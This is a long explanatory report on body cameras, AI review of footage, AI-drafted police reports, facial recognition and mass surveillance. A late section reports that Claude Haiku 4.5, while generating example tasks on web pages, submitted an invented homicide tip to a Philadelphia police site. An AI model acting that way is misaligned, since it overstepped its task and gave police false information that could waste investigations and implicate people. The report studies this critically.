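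The comparison of days doesn't explain the null results from trials that randomized shifts. Everyone on a camera shift was supposed to wear a camera, so the effect shouldn't have been diluted in the same way. The Rialto trial also randomized shifts, and it found one of the largest reductions. Habits could still carry over between shifts and hide an effect, but the Brazilian officers showed no such carry-over in their use of force.

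How much force police used beforehand probably matters as well. In Santa Catarina, an index of force, arrests and charges for resisting police fell nearly five times as much in areas where police had used more force before the trial, a statistically significant difference. Cameras may therefore have the most effect where relations between police and residents are worst, and little effect in a department that has already reduced avoidable force. Nearly all the benefit also came from calls that dispatchers had rated as low-risk, though the gap between these and high-risk calls could be due to chance. If the gap is real, it may be because a camera can stop an argument from escalating but makes little difference when a suspect is armed.

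Compliance with recording rules varies, even when the rules are strict. The Brazilian state of Santa Catarina required officers to record their interactions with the public, but they recorded only 24% of the calls attended by the camera group. Many of those calls involved nobody to record, so the shortfall is smaller than it seems. A trial in Rio de Janeiro produced very little footage because few officers followed the rules. Such a trial can show that a department failed to get its officers to use cameras, but not whether cameras work when officers use them.

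Cameras may also change the behaviour of willing officers more than that of reluctant ones. Jefferys and colleagues found an average fall of 31% in force and complaints in two camera trials with volunteers, in Las Vegas and Orlando. Both trials assigned cameras at random among the volunteers, so better officers choosing cameras can't alone explain the fall. But the estimate comes from only two trials and didn't differ significantly from the results for compulsory programmes. A department that wants to restrain its most aggressive officers also can't rely on them to volunteer.

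Making a camera more noticeable doesn't necessarily reduce the use of force. Police1, a trade news site, reports on a randomized trial, using data from 2017, in which some officers wore a bright sticker reading "VIDEO & AUDIO" on their cameras. Officers with the sticker used force at a higher rate, although the researchers had expected both officers and civilians to show more restraint.

*Body-worn camera footage analysis of use-of-force encounters* (2026) looks for an explanation in the recordings. Officers whose cameras had the sticker had more opportunities to act in ways the people they dealt with would see as fair, such as listening and explaining decisions, but didn't take them. This is evidence against the idea that a stronger reminder of the camera calms everyone down. The trial compared cameras with and without the sticker, so it doesn't show that cameras themselves increase force.

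### Why fewer complaints may not mean better policing

Complaints can fall because officers behave better or because people are less willing to complain. People may drop a weak or false complaint after learning that there is a recording, but they may also drop a good one if they are embarrassed by how they look on video or expect police to use the footage against them. Lum and colleagues therefore don't treat the 17% fall in complaints as proof of better conduct.

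*A randomized controlled trial of the impact of body-worn camera activation* (Huff, Katz and Hedberg, 2020) studied the effects of both giving Phoenix officers a camera and switching it on. According to CrimeSolutions' *Body-worn Cameras*, complaints in Phoenix fell significantly while use of force rose significantly, so a department that looked only at complaints would have wrongly concluded that its officers were using less force.

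Force records are also imperfect because officers usually write them. If cameras make officers report minor force they used to leave out, recorded force can stay the same even as actual force falls. Yokum and colleagues think it unlikely that this hid a large effect in Washington. They also counted serious force separately, since it is harder to leave out, but such incidents were too rare to settle the question.

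Researchers could avoid both problems by having trained observers rate how officers behave in a random sample of encounters, instead of relying on officers' reports or civilians' complaints. The observers would need to rate officers with and without cameras, for example by riding along on patrol. Officers might behave better in front of an observer, which would make any effect of the camera harder to detect.

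### Footage as evidence

Body camera footage may show who is telling the truth even if the cameras don't change anyone's behaviour. Deterrence should change behaviour across thousands of encounters, while footage may matter in only a handful of disputed ones. The Lab @ DC accepts that cameras may affect a few incidents without a detectable change in the average.

If footage helps to settle complaints, investigators should close fewer of them for lack of facts. In Washington, they closed about 48 complaints a year for this reason per 1,000 officers without cameras, and about 40 per 1,000 officers with them. They upheld 39 complaints per 1,000 officers without cameras and 56 with them. Both differences are in the direction supporters of cameras would expect, but either could easily be due to chance. The true effect on complaints closed for lack of facts could be anywhere from 73% fewer to 40%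 more.

Cain mentions recent evidence elsewhere that footage makes investigators more likely to uphold a complaint. That would improve accountability even if the number of complaints didn't change. But an upheld complaint doesn't necessarily lead to punishment for the officer, as the Kellson case shows.

The evidence on prosecutions is also inconclusive. In Washington, prosecutors pursued an estimated 7% more charges from arrests by officers with cameras, but the range around that estimate runs from 8% fewer to 23% more. The data covered only the charges police first brought, so they missed cases in which prosecutors changed the charge.

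*Body-worn cameras* (2021, updated October 2026), a guide by the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, summarises a 2023 review of 12 studies on criminal cases. Charges, guilty pleas and convictions all rose with cameras, but none of the increases was statistically significant. The guide reports larger effects on most of these outcomes in domestic violence cases, where footage could be especially useful because it can record injuries and a victim's first account. But all the domestic violence studies used weaker, non-randomised designs, so the larger effects may come from how researchers chose the cases.

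Most of the studies also couldn't show whether officers had recorded the incident or whether anyone had used the footage. If a prosecutor never watched a video, a study can't measure how useful it would have been. The conviction rate is a poor measure of the footage's value, because footage that clears an innocent person lowers the rate. Extra evidence can also slow cases down.

Washington spent $1 million on its cameras and expected to spend $2 million a year on storing the footage, according to Brookings. A city could measure the value of its footage directly, without waiting for officers' behaviour to change, by taking a random sample of closed complaints that have video. Some investigators would judge each complaint from the written file alone, and others from the file and the video. Researchers would then count how often the video changed the decision, and in whose favour.

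## Who reviews body-camera footage, and does AI review help?

Nobody watches most body-camera footage, and police usually decide who sees the rest. Software can now search far more footage than people can. In early trials, officers spoke somewhat more professionally when software reviewed their footage, but there is little evidence yet that they used less force or made fewer illegal stops.

### From the camera to the public

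A body camera usually starts saving video when the officer presses a button, although many models also keep the half-minute or so before that, often without sound. After the shift, the officer docks the camera and the video uploads to a server. The officer labels each recording, and the label often determines how long the department keeps it. Prosecutors and defence lawyers may receive the video as evidence, and reporters or relatives can request it under public records laws.

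In New York, the label also affects who is likely to check the video. Officers label each recording with the level of the encounter, from a request for information (Level 1) to an arrest or summons (Level 4). At Level 3, a stop, the person isn't free to leave and the officer must file a stop report. If an officer labels a stop as Level 2 and files no report, the stop isn't counted in the statistics, and auditors find it only if they happen to pick that video.

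A federal court ruled in 2013 that New York's stop-and-frisk practices were unconstitutional, ordered police to wear cameras and appointed a monitor. The *Thirty-Second Report* (2026), by the current monitor, Mylan Denerstein, covers the last three months of 2025. Officers recorded 96% of the audited stops from start to finish, up from 90% a year earlier. But the monitor's team can't estimate how many stops officers made with their cameras off, because those stops left no footage to sample.

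The team also found 38 stops in the footage, and officers had filed no report for seven of them (18%). With so few cases, the true share could be from about 9% to 33%. Auditors could find some unrecorded stops by comparing dispatch logs with the video, though a stop made on a hunch may not appear in either.

Police can also keep existing footage from the public. ProPublica, a US investigative news organisation, examined 101 police killings from June 2022 and confirmed that body-camera video existed for 79 of them. About 18 months later, authorities or families had released the video in 33 cases. When reporters requested the other 46, police refused or didn't answer in 26 cases, sent the footage free in six, and asked for a fee in 14. The fees ranged from $19 to nearly $16,000. Someone willing to request the footage and pay the fees could therefore have seen video of 53 of the 79 killings.

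Police have good reasons to withhold some footage from the public, since it may show injured people or the inside of a home. New York police told ProPublica that they had to balance transparency with privacy, but didn't say which policies required them to withhold video. ProPublica found that police have often withheld footage from civilian investigators too, though privacy is a weaker reason to do so because investigators can watch it without publishing it.

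### What supervisors miss

New York sergeants and lieutenants review officers' stop reports. They rarely find a problem, even though other reviewers find many:

| Reviewer, last quarter of 2025 | Stops judged unlawful | Frisks judged unlawful | Searches judged unlawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor's team | 9% | 24% | 25% |
| The police department's central auditors | 6% | 11% | 15% |
| Precincts and other units inspecting themselves | 7% | 16% | 11% |
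| First-line supervisors | 2% | 8% | 8% |

A strict monitor can't fully explain the gap, because the department's own auditors found three times as many unlawful stops as the supervisors did. The auditors drew a separate sample, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. The gap was even wider in 2022 for the Neighborhood Safety Teams, which make many stops on their own initiative. Supervisors approved every stop in the monitor's audit of these teams, but the monitor judged only 63% lawful.

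Central audits can also miss a whole unit. The NYPD didn't audit stops by its Community Response Team, another specialised unit, from March 2023 until March 2026, according to Queens Eagle's *NYPD units continued unconstitutional stops in 2025, federal monitor finds*.

### Teaching software to recognise a stop

New York police recorded about 4.7 million videos of investigative encounters in 2023, while the monitor's team reviews about 575 encounters a quarter. AI review is meant to close this gap. Speech recognition turns the audio into text, and another program estimates who is speaking. A model then scores the words for things like courtesy, commands, threats or signs that an officer broke a rule. Some products also analyse tone of voice or the video images.

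Researchers at Stanford developed much of this method using traffic stops. In 2017, Rob Voigt and colleagues had people rate a sample of officers' remarks for respect, then trained a model to predict those ratings. Across nearly 1,000 stops, officers spoke less respectfully to Black drivers, even after the researchers accounted for other features of the stop. In 2023, Eugenia Rho and colleagues found that an officer's first 45 words, or about 27 seconds, helped predict whether a stop would lead to a search, handcuffing or arrest.

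The method can also help evaluate training. In Oakland, California, officers gave clearer reasons for stops and more reassurance after a course on treating drivers fairly, according to the University of Michigan's *Body camera footage reveals benefits of police training*. But this was a before-and-after comparison over a few weeks, so it can't show that the improvement lasted or that the course alone caused it.

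Voigt and colleagues then tested the method in New York for the court monitor, in the *Stanford Study of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (2026). They trained models on encounters that retired judges or the monitor's experts had already classified, and balanced the cases so that guessing would be right half the time:

| What the model had to do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Tell correctly labelled stops from lower-level encounters | 91% |
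| Find stops that officers had labelled as lower-level encounters | 73% |
| Tell unlawful stops from lawful ones | 72% |

The 73% figure would mean many false alarms in ordinary use, because hidden stops are rare. The judges found a stop in about 3% of the encounters that officers had marked as low-level. If the model caught 73% of hidden stops and wrongly flagged 27% of other encounters, then in 1,000 low-level encounters it would flag 22 of the 30 stops and 262 of the 970 others. Only about 8% of its flags would be correct.

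That is far too unreliable a basis for disciplining anyone, but a reviewer who watched the flagged videos would find hidden stops more than twice as often as one who picked videos at random. In the monitor's sample, reviewing the quarter of videos that the model rated most suspicious would have uncovered over half of the hidden stops.

The transcripts limit what the models can do. The speech software made about 31 errors per 100 words, and Voigt and colleagues called its speaker labels "largely unusable". A transcript also can't show whether an officer was blocking someone's way, which may determine whether that person was free to leave.

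Counting words revealed a problem the department could fix. In 1,770 encounters where officers recorded that they had asked for consent to search, the word "consent" came up in 13% and "search" in 46%. Officers often asked whether the person minded if they "checked" something. A "no" could mean either "I don't mind" or "don't search me", and people in the videos used it both ways.

### Does automated review change officers' behaviour?

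The best-tested commercial product is Truleo, which rates officers' professionalism from the audio and shows supervisors problems and conduct worth praising. A police official quoted in NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024) said it was well worth $36,000 a year because it helped supervisors catch bad habits and reinforce good ones.

*Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (2026), led by the criminologist Ian Adams, reports two randomized trials of AI review of body-camera footage. In a department under a consent decree, a court-enforced reform agreement, officers behaved unprofessionally less often when software reviewed their footage. In an agency without outside oversight, officers had highly professional interactions more often.

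The first department was in Aurora, Colorado, where incidents of profanity, insults, threats and inappropriate language fell by 57% among 220 officers, according to The Denver Post's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras*. The second was the sheriff's office in Richland County, South Carolina. Outside oversight could explain the different results, but with only two agencies, so could differences in how officers behaved before the trials.

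*AI, body-worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* reports less conclusive results from a six-month trial in two small Arizona departments, Apache Junction and Casa Grande. Officers randomly assigned to Truleo were more likely to earn a high professionalism rating, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Use of force fell significantly in Apache Junction. It also fell in some analyses that combined the departments, but those results were sensitive to corrections for multiple comparisons. The $501,238 in research funding came from Arnold Ventures, a US philanthropy, not the vendor.

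Truleo's own software produced the professionalism ratings in Arizona. If officers learn which phrases earn a good rating, their scores could rise even if they treat people no better. Blind ratings by trained observers would guard against this. *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, a civil liberties evaluation of Truleo, also calls for independent tests of the software's claimed benefits.

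Researchers have compared a rival product, TrustStat, with human raters. In an earlier trial in Virginia Beach, trained raters had watched hundreds of clips to see whether a de-escalation course improved officers' communication. *Artificial intelligence in police research* reports how TrustStat scored the same footage. Officers who repeated commands tended to get lower respect scores from TrustStat (a correlation of −0.38), and those whom people rated as empathetic tended to get higher ones (0.22). Even the stronger correlation means that the two measures shared only about 14% of their variation.

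TrustStat's scores and the human ratings both showed that the course had helped, but on different measures. The software's scores showed more respect and calm, while the human raters saw fewer repeated commands. Polis Solutions made both the course and the software that scored it, and refused to explain the scoring because it was a trade secret. The scores may still be right, but a department would have trouble defending them if an officer challenged a bad rating.

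### Reports that software writes

Software can also audit what officers write. Abrams and Choi trained a language model on 41,332 stops that lawyers had assessed, and it identified illegal stops from the written accounts with over 90% accuracy. But the model relies on the officer's version of events, so a stop may look lawful if the officer invents a good reason for it.

Axon, the largest US maker of body cameras, sells Draft One, which transcribes a camera's audio and uses a language model to draft a police report. The officer is supposed to correct the draft and add anything the microphone missed, such as a weapon that nobody mentioned.

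Axon advertises the product with a testimonial from Fort Collins, Colorado, that it cut report-writing time by 82%. *No Man's Hand* (2024), a randomized trial by Adams and colleagues with 85 officers and 755 reports in Manchester, New Hampshire, found no significant effect on writing time. Matthew Barter, a Manchester police lieutenant who worked on the trial, told Proof News (*Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*) that officers probably lost time checking drafts and still had to enter other data themselves. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, also found no time savings, according to EFF, a US digital rights group.

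Axon replied that its figures reflect many agencies' experience and that Draft One saved 2.2 million minutes across 100,000 reports in its first year. That is 22 minutes a report, but users can misjudge how much time they save. In *Writing at the speed of hype* (Boehme, Adams and colleagues, 2025), 48% of the Manchester officers who had used the tool thought it saved them time. In an interview with KQED, Adams also warned against reading too much into one department's results.

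The drafts may also be less accurate. Adams and colleagues asked 92 police supervisors to rate 80 reports without telling them which ones AI had helped write. The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy, but they couldn't tell which reports were AI-assisted and approved about 22% of both kinds. The accuracy result is only suggestive, because accuracy was one of six ratings and the difference might not remain statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. The supervisors also rated how accurate the reports seemed, without checking them against the video.

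Prosecutors in King County, Washington, found that Draft One had placed an officer at a scene where the officer wasn't present, Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion* reports. The prosecutor's office decided in 2024 not to accept any police narratives written with AI.

Such errors are hard to trace because Draft One doesn't normally keep the original draft. EFF found that it disappears when the officer closes the window, so it is often impossible to tell which words came from the software and which from the officer. If an officer generates several drafts, nobody can compare them later. With the original draft, a defence lawyer could see whether the officer corrected a mistake, missed one, or added a detail that strengthened the case.

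At least two US states have laws on AI-written police reports. Utah requires the report to disclose the use of AI and the officer to certify that it is accurate, though certification adds little if officers sign without checking. California's law, in force since January 2026, also requires police to keep the first draft for as long as the final report and to record which footage the software used. Those records would let a court reconstruct how the report was written.

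However, keeping the draft doesn't protect the officer's memory. In RTI International's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), a podcast funded by the US Justice Department, Adams argues that officers remember an event better if they write about it than if they review someone else's text. Adams suggests that they make notes or dictate their own account before the software produces a draft, which would also leave a record of what they remembered before reading it.

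### Edmonton points the cameras the other way

Tools for reviewing officers can also rate civilians. The plans for the Arizona trial included Truleo's measures of civilians' gratitude, risk and noncompliance, according to Arnold Ventures.

Police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition in December 2025. The Associated Press reported that about 50 officers would wear them and that the software would look for roughly 7,000 people. Most were on the watchlist because police had marked them as violent, armed, likely to escape or otherwise high-risk, and about 700 had serious warrants. Police said the aim was to keep officers safe. In 2019, Axon had accepted its ethics board's advice not to put face matching on its cameras because the technology wasn't reliable enough.

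Officers in the Edmonton trial didn't receive alerts on the street. Staff checked the matches later, which was a sensible way to count errors without anyone being stopped because of one. If officers later receive live alerts, a false match could lead them to believe that a harmless stranger is armed and dangerous. Reformers had promoted body cameras as a check on police, but the trial used them to identify members of the public. The trial also began before Alberta's privacy commissioner had finished reviewing it.

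### Who has to act on the results

Finding misconduct has rarely led to discipline in New York. In 2024, the police department's own auditors identified more than 4,000 improper stops, frisks or searches. Only eight led to a "command discipline", a penalty imposed by a supervisor, and another 110 led to a negative comment on an officer's record. Some of the 4,000 were probably honest mistakes that called for retraining. But the NYPD Monitor concludes in the *Monitor's 2025 End of Year Report* (2026) that relying on training without discipline has been ineffective.

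Better software would flag more violations, but the same supervisors could still overlook them. It could help more if the results also went to someone outside the chain of command, and if the department had to respond to each serious finding by a deadline. Police leaders can drop even a useful tool if nothing requires them to keep it. Aurora had stopped using Truleo months before its results came out.

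A city could test this by randomly assigning its precincts to two groups. In one, only sergeants would receive the software's flags. In the other, an outside reviewer would also receive them, and commanders would have to explain in writing what they did about each confirmed violation. Lawyers who didn't know which group a precinct was in would then judge a random sample of later stops from the full video.

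## What changes when AI monitors a whole population?

AI lets a government or company watch everyone cheaply, because software can now do much of the looking, listening and reading that used to require people. In London, live facial recognition has scanned millions of faces with very few false alerts. But better software doesn't determine who belongs on a watchlist or how officers treat the people it flags. A government that wants to find its critics would find more of them with an accurate system.

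### The cost of attention

In 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 staff and more than 170,000 informers in a country of 16 million, or roughly one staff member or informer for every 60 residents.

AI has made body-camera footage much cheaper to review. If New York's 4.7 million videos of police encounters from 2023 average ten minutes each, paying people $40 an hour to watch them all would cost about $31 million. OpenAI sold speech recognition that year for 0.6 cents a minute, so transcribing the videos would cost about $280,000. Even rough transcripts let someone search millions of videos for a name or phrase.

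Newer models can also describe what happens in a video, read messages in many languages, and link a face, a number plate and a phone to the same person. A year of sightings of a car can reveal much more about its driver than a single sighting, including where the driver sleeps, worships and sees a doctor.

Hundreds of US police departments have a real-time crime centre, where staff follow live feeds. KQED's *Flock Is Catching Flak* reports that many now use AI software such as Axon's Fusus, which combines the feeds so that police can watch an entire city from one place. Officers say the centres help them find missing children and check a dangerous scene before anyone goes in. A live view could also prevent some armed responses to false alarms, since a dispatcher who sees fireworks on a camera needn't send officers to a gunshot alert.

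In a 2019 review of 40 years of research on CCTV, Eric Piza, Brandon Welsh and colleagues found about 13% less crime where police or councils installed cameras, mostly in places such as car parks, with no significant effect on violence. Crime fell more where operators actively watched the screens. AI could monitor every camera continuously, but nobody has shown that software deters crime as well as a person who can call for help.

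Flock Safety runs the best-known US network of number plate readers. The company has said its cameras make more than 20 billion vehicle scans a month, or about 70 for every registered vehicle in the country. Departments can share their records, so an officer in one state can look for a car in another.

Once sensors are in place, a company can give them new uses with a software update. Flock also sells microphones that detect gunshots, and *Flock’s Gunshot Detection Microphones Will Start Listening for Human Voices* (Guariglia, 2025) warned that they would begin to detect "human distress" as well. *Victory! Flock Ends Rollout of Audio “Distress Detection” of Human Voices* (Guariglia, 2026) reported that Flock dropped the pilot of this feature in July 2026. Distress is a much vaguer target than gunfire, since children also scream when they play. Officers who arrived to an empty street would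 also have no shell casings to look for to confirm the alert.

### A million people and a hundred targets

Suppose a city scans a million people every day to find 100 wanted people, and its software catches 99% of them:

| False positive rate | False alerts a day | Correct alerts a day | Precision | Innocent people flagged at least once in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 99 | 9% | 31% |
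| 0.01% | 100 | 99 | 50% | 3.6% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 99 | 91% | 0.4% |

For a false positive rate *q* and *n* daily scans, the last column comes from

$$P(\text{flagged at least once}) = 1-(1-q)^n$$

This assumes that errors are independent, so that a false alert yesterday doesn't make another one today more likely. Real errors cluster, because a person who looks like a wanted man today will still look like him tomorrow. In the extreme case, a rate of 0.1% would mean that the same 1,000 people get a false alert every day and nobody else ever gets one. Police would have the same daily workload, but those 1,000 people would suffer all the harm.

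Arrests lower the precision of the alerts. If police caught 99 of the 100 targets on the first day, only one would be left on the second, and even the best system in the table would produce ten false alerts for each correct one. To keep the cameras useful, police would have to add names to the watchlist, perhaps of people wanted for less serious offences.

Each new use of the system also adds errors. If the city watched for 20 kinds of event, each with a false positive rate of 0.001%, it would get about 200 false alerts a day. If the errors were independent, about 7% of innocent residents would trigger at least one false alert in a year.

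### Live facial recognition in Britain

In 2018, The Independent's *Facial recognition trial in London results in zero arrests, Metropolitan Police confirm* reported that 98% of the London force's facial recognition alerts had been false. In 2025, the force scanned more than 3.5 million faces and made 1,010 arrests, according to South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports 12 false alerts for the year, or about one for every 290,000 faces. If each arrest followed a correct alert, about 99% of the alerts were correct. The true figure is probably higher, because some correct alerts didn't lead to an arrest.

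Better software surely explains much of this very large improvement, but police also changed their watchlists, thresholds and locations, so the figures don't show how much of it came from the software.

Results still depend heavily on where police use the cameras. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* describes the force's use of cameras mounted on lampposts and other street furniture in Croydon from October 2025 to March 2026. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that opposes the technology, reported the results of a British Transport Police trial at London railway stations in a post titled *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports figures for Essex that come from the software's maker.

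| Deployment | Faces scanned | Result | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croydon, 2025–26 | 470,000 | 173 arrests | 1 |
| London stations, 2026 | 330,000 | No correct alerts | 1 |
| Essex, from April 2026 | 353,000 | 57 arrests | 0 |

Croydon and the stations had similar false positive rates, but nearly every alert in Croydon was right, while the only one at the stations was wrong. Wanted people may rarely have used those stations while the cameras were on, or the software may have missed them. The same uncertainty applies to a British immigration trial in February 2026. Officials scanned thousands of ferry passengers arriving from Dublin over three days and matched none of them to a list of 6,535 suspected offenders, according to The Detail's *Dublin-Holyhead facial recognition trial scans thousands but finds no matches*.

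Police records of arrests and false alerts don't show how many targets a system misses, so testers have to measure that by sending known faces past it. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested the software used in Essex on video of 401 volunteers who had walked past police cameras among ordinary crowds in 2022. The software recognized them 89% of the time. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that when University of Cambridge researchers sent paid actors past the Essex cameras, the same software at the same threshold recognized only 50.7%. The laboratory's volunteers walked on bright days and were told not to look down at their phones, which may explain part of the gap.

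A longer watchlist also produces more false alerts, because each extra face is another chance to match the wrong person. The laboratory estimates one false alert per 57,000 passers-by with 1,800 faces on the list, and one per 5,700 with 18,000. With 180,000 faces, the rate would be about one in 570, or roughly 1,750 false alerts a day in a city that scans a million people daily. These rates are imprecise, since only three volunteers triggered false alerts even with the longest list tested, but they show why results from a small local list are a poor guide to how a national one would perform.

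Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) presents results well below the national ceiling of one false alert per 1,000 faces as reassuring. That ceiling is far too high for mass screening, since the London force could have produced 3,500 false alerts in 2025 without exceeding it.

### Who gets the false alerts

In the year to September 2025, eight of the London force's ten false alerts involved Black people. The force said that the sample was very small and that no demographic imbalance was statistically significant, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*.

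Chance is unlikely to explain why eight of the ten false alerts were for Black people. Black people make up about 13.5% of Londoners. Even if they made up 40% of those who passed the cameras, they would receive at least eight of ten false alerts by chance only about once in 80 times. About half of those scanned would have to be Black before the result stopped looking unusual. The watchlist might explain the pattern, because a list with many Black faces gives Black passers-by more chances of a wrong match, but Black Londoners would still be subject to most of the mistakes.

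Eight people in three million is a small number, and the force says it has never arrested anyone because of a false live alert, but a stop can still be unpleasant. In February 2024, officers stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black volunteer who works to keep young people away from knives, near London Bridge after a false match. He said they kept him for about 20 minutes and asked for his fingerprints, although he had shown them identification.

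In Essex, the concern was unequal rates of correct matches. The Cambridge researchers found that the software identified Black participants more reliably than others, and Wilding and Booth report that the force suspended its cameras, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. The laboratory found a gap in the same direction, 94% for Black men and 86% for white men, but it wasn't statistically significant. Such a gap doesn't cause innocent people to be accused, but it does mean that a wanted white man is more likely to walk past unnoticed than a wanted Black man.

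The threshold can affect whether false alert rates differ significantly between groups. With 18,000 faces on the list, the laboratory considered the software equitable at a threshold of 55 but not at 50. At 50, the rates differed significantly between groups and exceeded one in 1,000 for the worst-affected group.

### Arrests and crime

The cameras clearly help police find wanted people, including some accused of rape and kidnapping, but it is less clear that they reduce crime. The London force credits the Croydon pilot with a 10.5% fall in crime compared with a year earlier, but it gives no figure for similar areas without cameras. Police made 173 arrests, one for every 35 minutes of scanning, so the cameras ran for only about 100 hours, or about 2% of the six months. Arresting repeat offenders could reduce crime even when the cameras are off, but other changes could also explain the fall.

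Big Brother Watch says that a Cambridge study found no noticeable effect on crime in Essex during or after facial recognition deployments. In the University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a ‘Wild West’*, the law scholar Karen Yeung objects more broadly that the early trials in London and South Wales failed to take account of the technology's social effects.

London's police plan to put live facial recognition cameras in Soho and the West End by the end of 2026, and their commissioner wants to use AI to analyse ordinary CCTV, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Analysing CCTV with AI could allow police to judge what people are doing, as well as find faces on a list.

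### What better models can and can't fix

Better models can recognise faces and transcribe speech more accurately, and can check one sensor against another. A system that detects a bang could check the footage from the nearest camera before alerting anyone, which could prevent many of the alerts set off by fireworks that have wasted police time.

Missing ground truth is harder to fix. As long as nobody knows which unconfirmed bangs were gunshots, evaluators can't use more recordings of the same kind to tell whether a new model recognises gunfire better than the old one.

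Another problem is that some alerts rely on vague categories. Software can check whether a face matches a photograph because that question has a right answer. "Suspicious", "in distress" and "likely to offend" have no agreed meaning, so an accurate model mostly reproduces the judgment of whoever labelled its training data. Even a watchlist can be vague in this way, because a match can be correct while the reason for the stop is disputed. Big Brother Watch complains in *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners* that most people flagged in London weren't wanted for arrest. Many alerts concern people under court orders, such as registered sex offenders, whom police want to check.

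The accuracy of an alert does not determine how people respond to it. At Kenwood High School, police drew their guns on a student after staff had already found the software's mistake. When officials misuse a system to follow a journalist or former partner, greater accuracy makes the misuse more effective.

Evidence from police tools, such as the confirmation rates for gunshot alerts, is a weak guide to how accurate modern AI will be. ShotSpotter's classifier works from a few seconds of sound, whereas a current model can examine a whole scene. A trial of 17 microphones is also weak evidence of how continuous monitoring of everyone would affect crime. Such monitoring might prevent much more crime and do much more harm. Findings about how people handle alerts probably transfer best, because an AI system would still send its alerts to the same dispatchers, officers and supervisors.

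### When a chatbot company decides whom to report

AI companies now scan private conversations for signs of violence and must decide which users to report to police. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in western Canada. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had flagged and banned the suspect's ChatGPT account about eight months earlier without telling police.

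O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. After an automated system detected the account, human reviewers looked for "credible and imminent planning" of violence but didn't find it. Employees had discussed whether to contact police, according to ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal.

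OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for contacting police, so a user no longer has to name a target, method and time. O'Leary says the company would report the same account today. Its system for catching banned users also missed a second account the suspect had opened, which the company discovered only after police named the suspect.

Loosening the criteria for reporting users to police could save lives, but it will also send police to more harmless people. Many people write violent fiction, vent their anger or describe frightening thoughts to get help. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, 50 of whom are planning an attack. A system that catches 90% of them and wrongly reports one harmless user in 100,000 would report 45 attackers and about 5,000 harmless users, so fewer than one report in a hundred would identify an attacker.

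As with Chicago's lists, the harm depends on the response. A mental health worker might have a careful conversation with someone in a crisis, or armed officers might arrive at the person's home. Even a correct report might not prevent an attack. Canadian police said officers had already visited the suspect's home over mental health concerns and had once seized guns there, which the owner later got back.

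If a company fails to report a user who then commits a massacre, the public can find out, but a pointless police visit rarely makes the news. Companies therefore have an incentive to report too many people. ShotSpotter's New York contract creates a similar incentive, because it penalises missed gunshots but not false alarms. OpenAI has promised to be transparent about its reporting to police. To show whether its criteria work, it would have to publish how many users it reports, what police find and how often they use force.

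### When an AI sends the tip

AI can also corrupt the information police receive. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

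Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, which began "I may have information regarding this case." It then mentioned seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Anthropic said the model seemed to be producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone.

Records from the Philadelphia police's website for unsolved murders marked a false homicide tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. But Anthropic didn't find the incident until 28 September and told police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Police called the delay "unacceptable".

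One harmless incident shows that a model can produce a false tip without anyone intending it, but not that AI will flood police with them. If a tip line gets 100 messages a week and ten are useful, adding 900 invented ones would cut the useful share from 10% to 1%. A stricter spam filter might also discard tips from real witnesses, since a frightened person may leave the name and contact fields blank, as the model did.

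False reports would also make automated alerts harder to check. New York police count a 911 call as confirmation of a gunshot alert, which makes sense only if the caller heard something.

### Xinjiang

Authorities in Xinjiang, a region of western China, have used a flagging system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to help detain people on a vast scale. Most of those detained were Uyghurs and members of other Muslim minorities. The platform combined data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits. In *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch examined a copy of the app that officials used with the platform and found that it directed them to investigate people who used a lot of electricity, avoided using their front door or had certain messaging software on their phones.

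According to the China Cables, official documents leaked to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, the platform produced 24,412 names of "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang in one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to what the government calls education and training, which former detainees describe as internment. They placed another 706 in criminal detention. Under a separate bulletin, officials were to send any user of a file-sharing app for training if they couldn't rule out suspicion.

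The detentions are not evidence that anyone was dangerous, because the officials who detained people were following the same programme that had flagged them. Counting detentions as correct alerts would therefore give the system a misleading precision of 67%. The instruction about the file-sharing app also made uncertainty a reason to detain someone.

The Chinese government called the leaked documents fabricated. It says the centres taught job skills and countered extremism after deadly attacks, and that Xinjiang has had no terrorist attack since the end of 2016. Even if there have been no attacks since then, that doesn't show that the detentions prevented any, let alone that they were justified.

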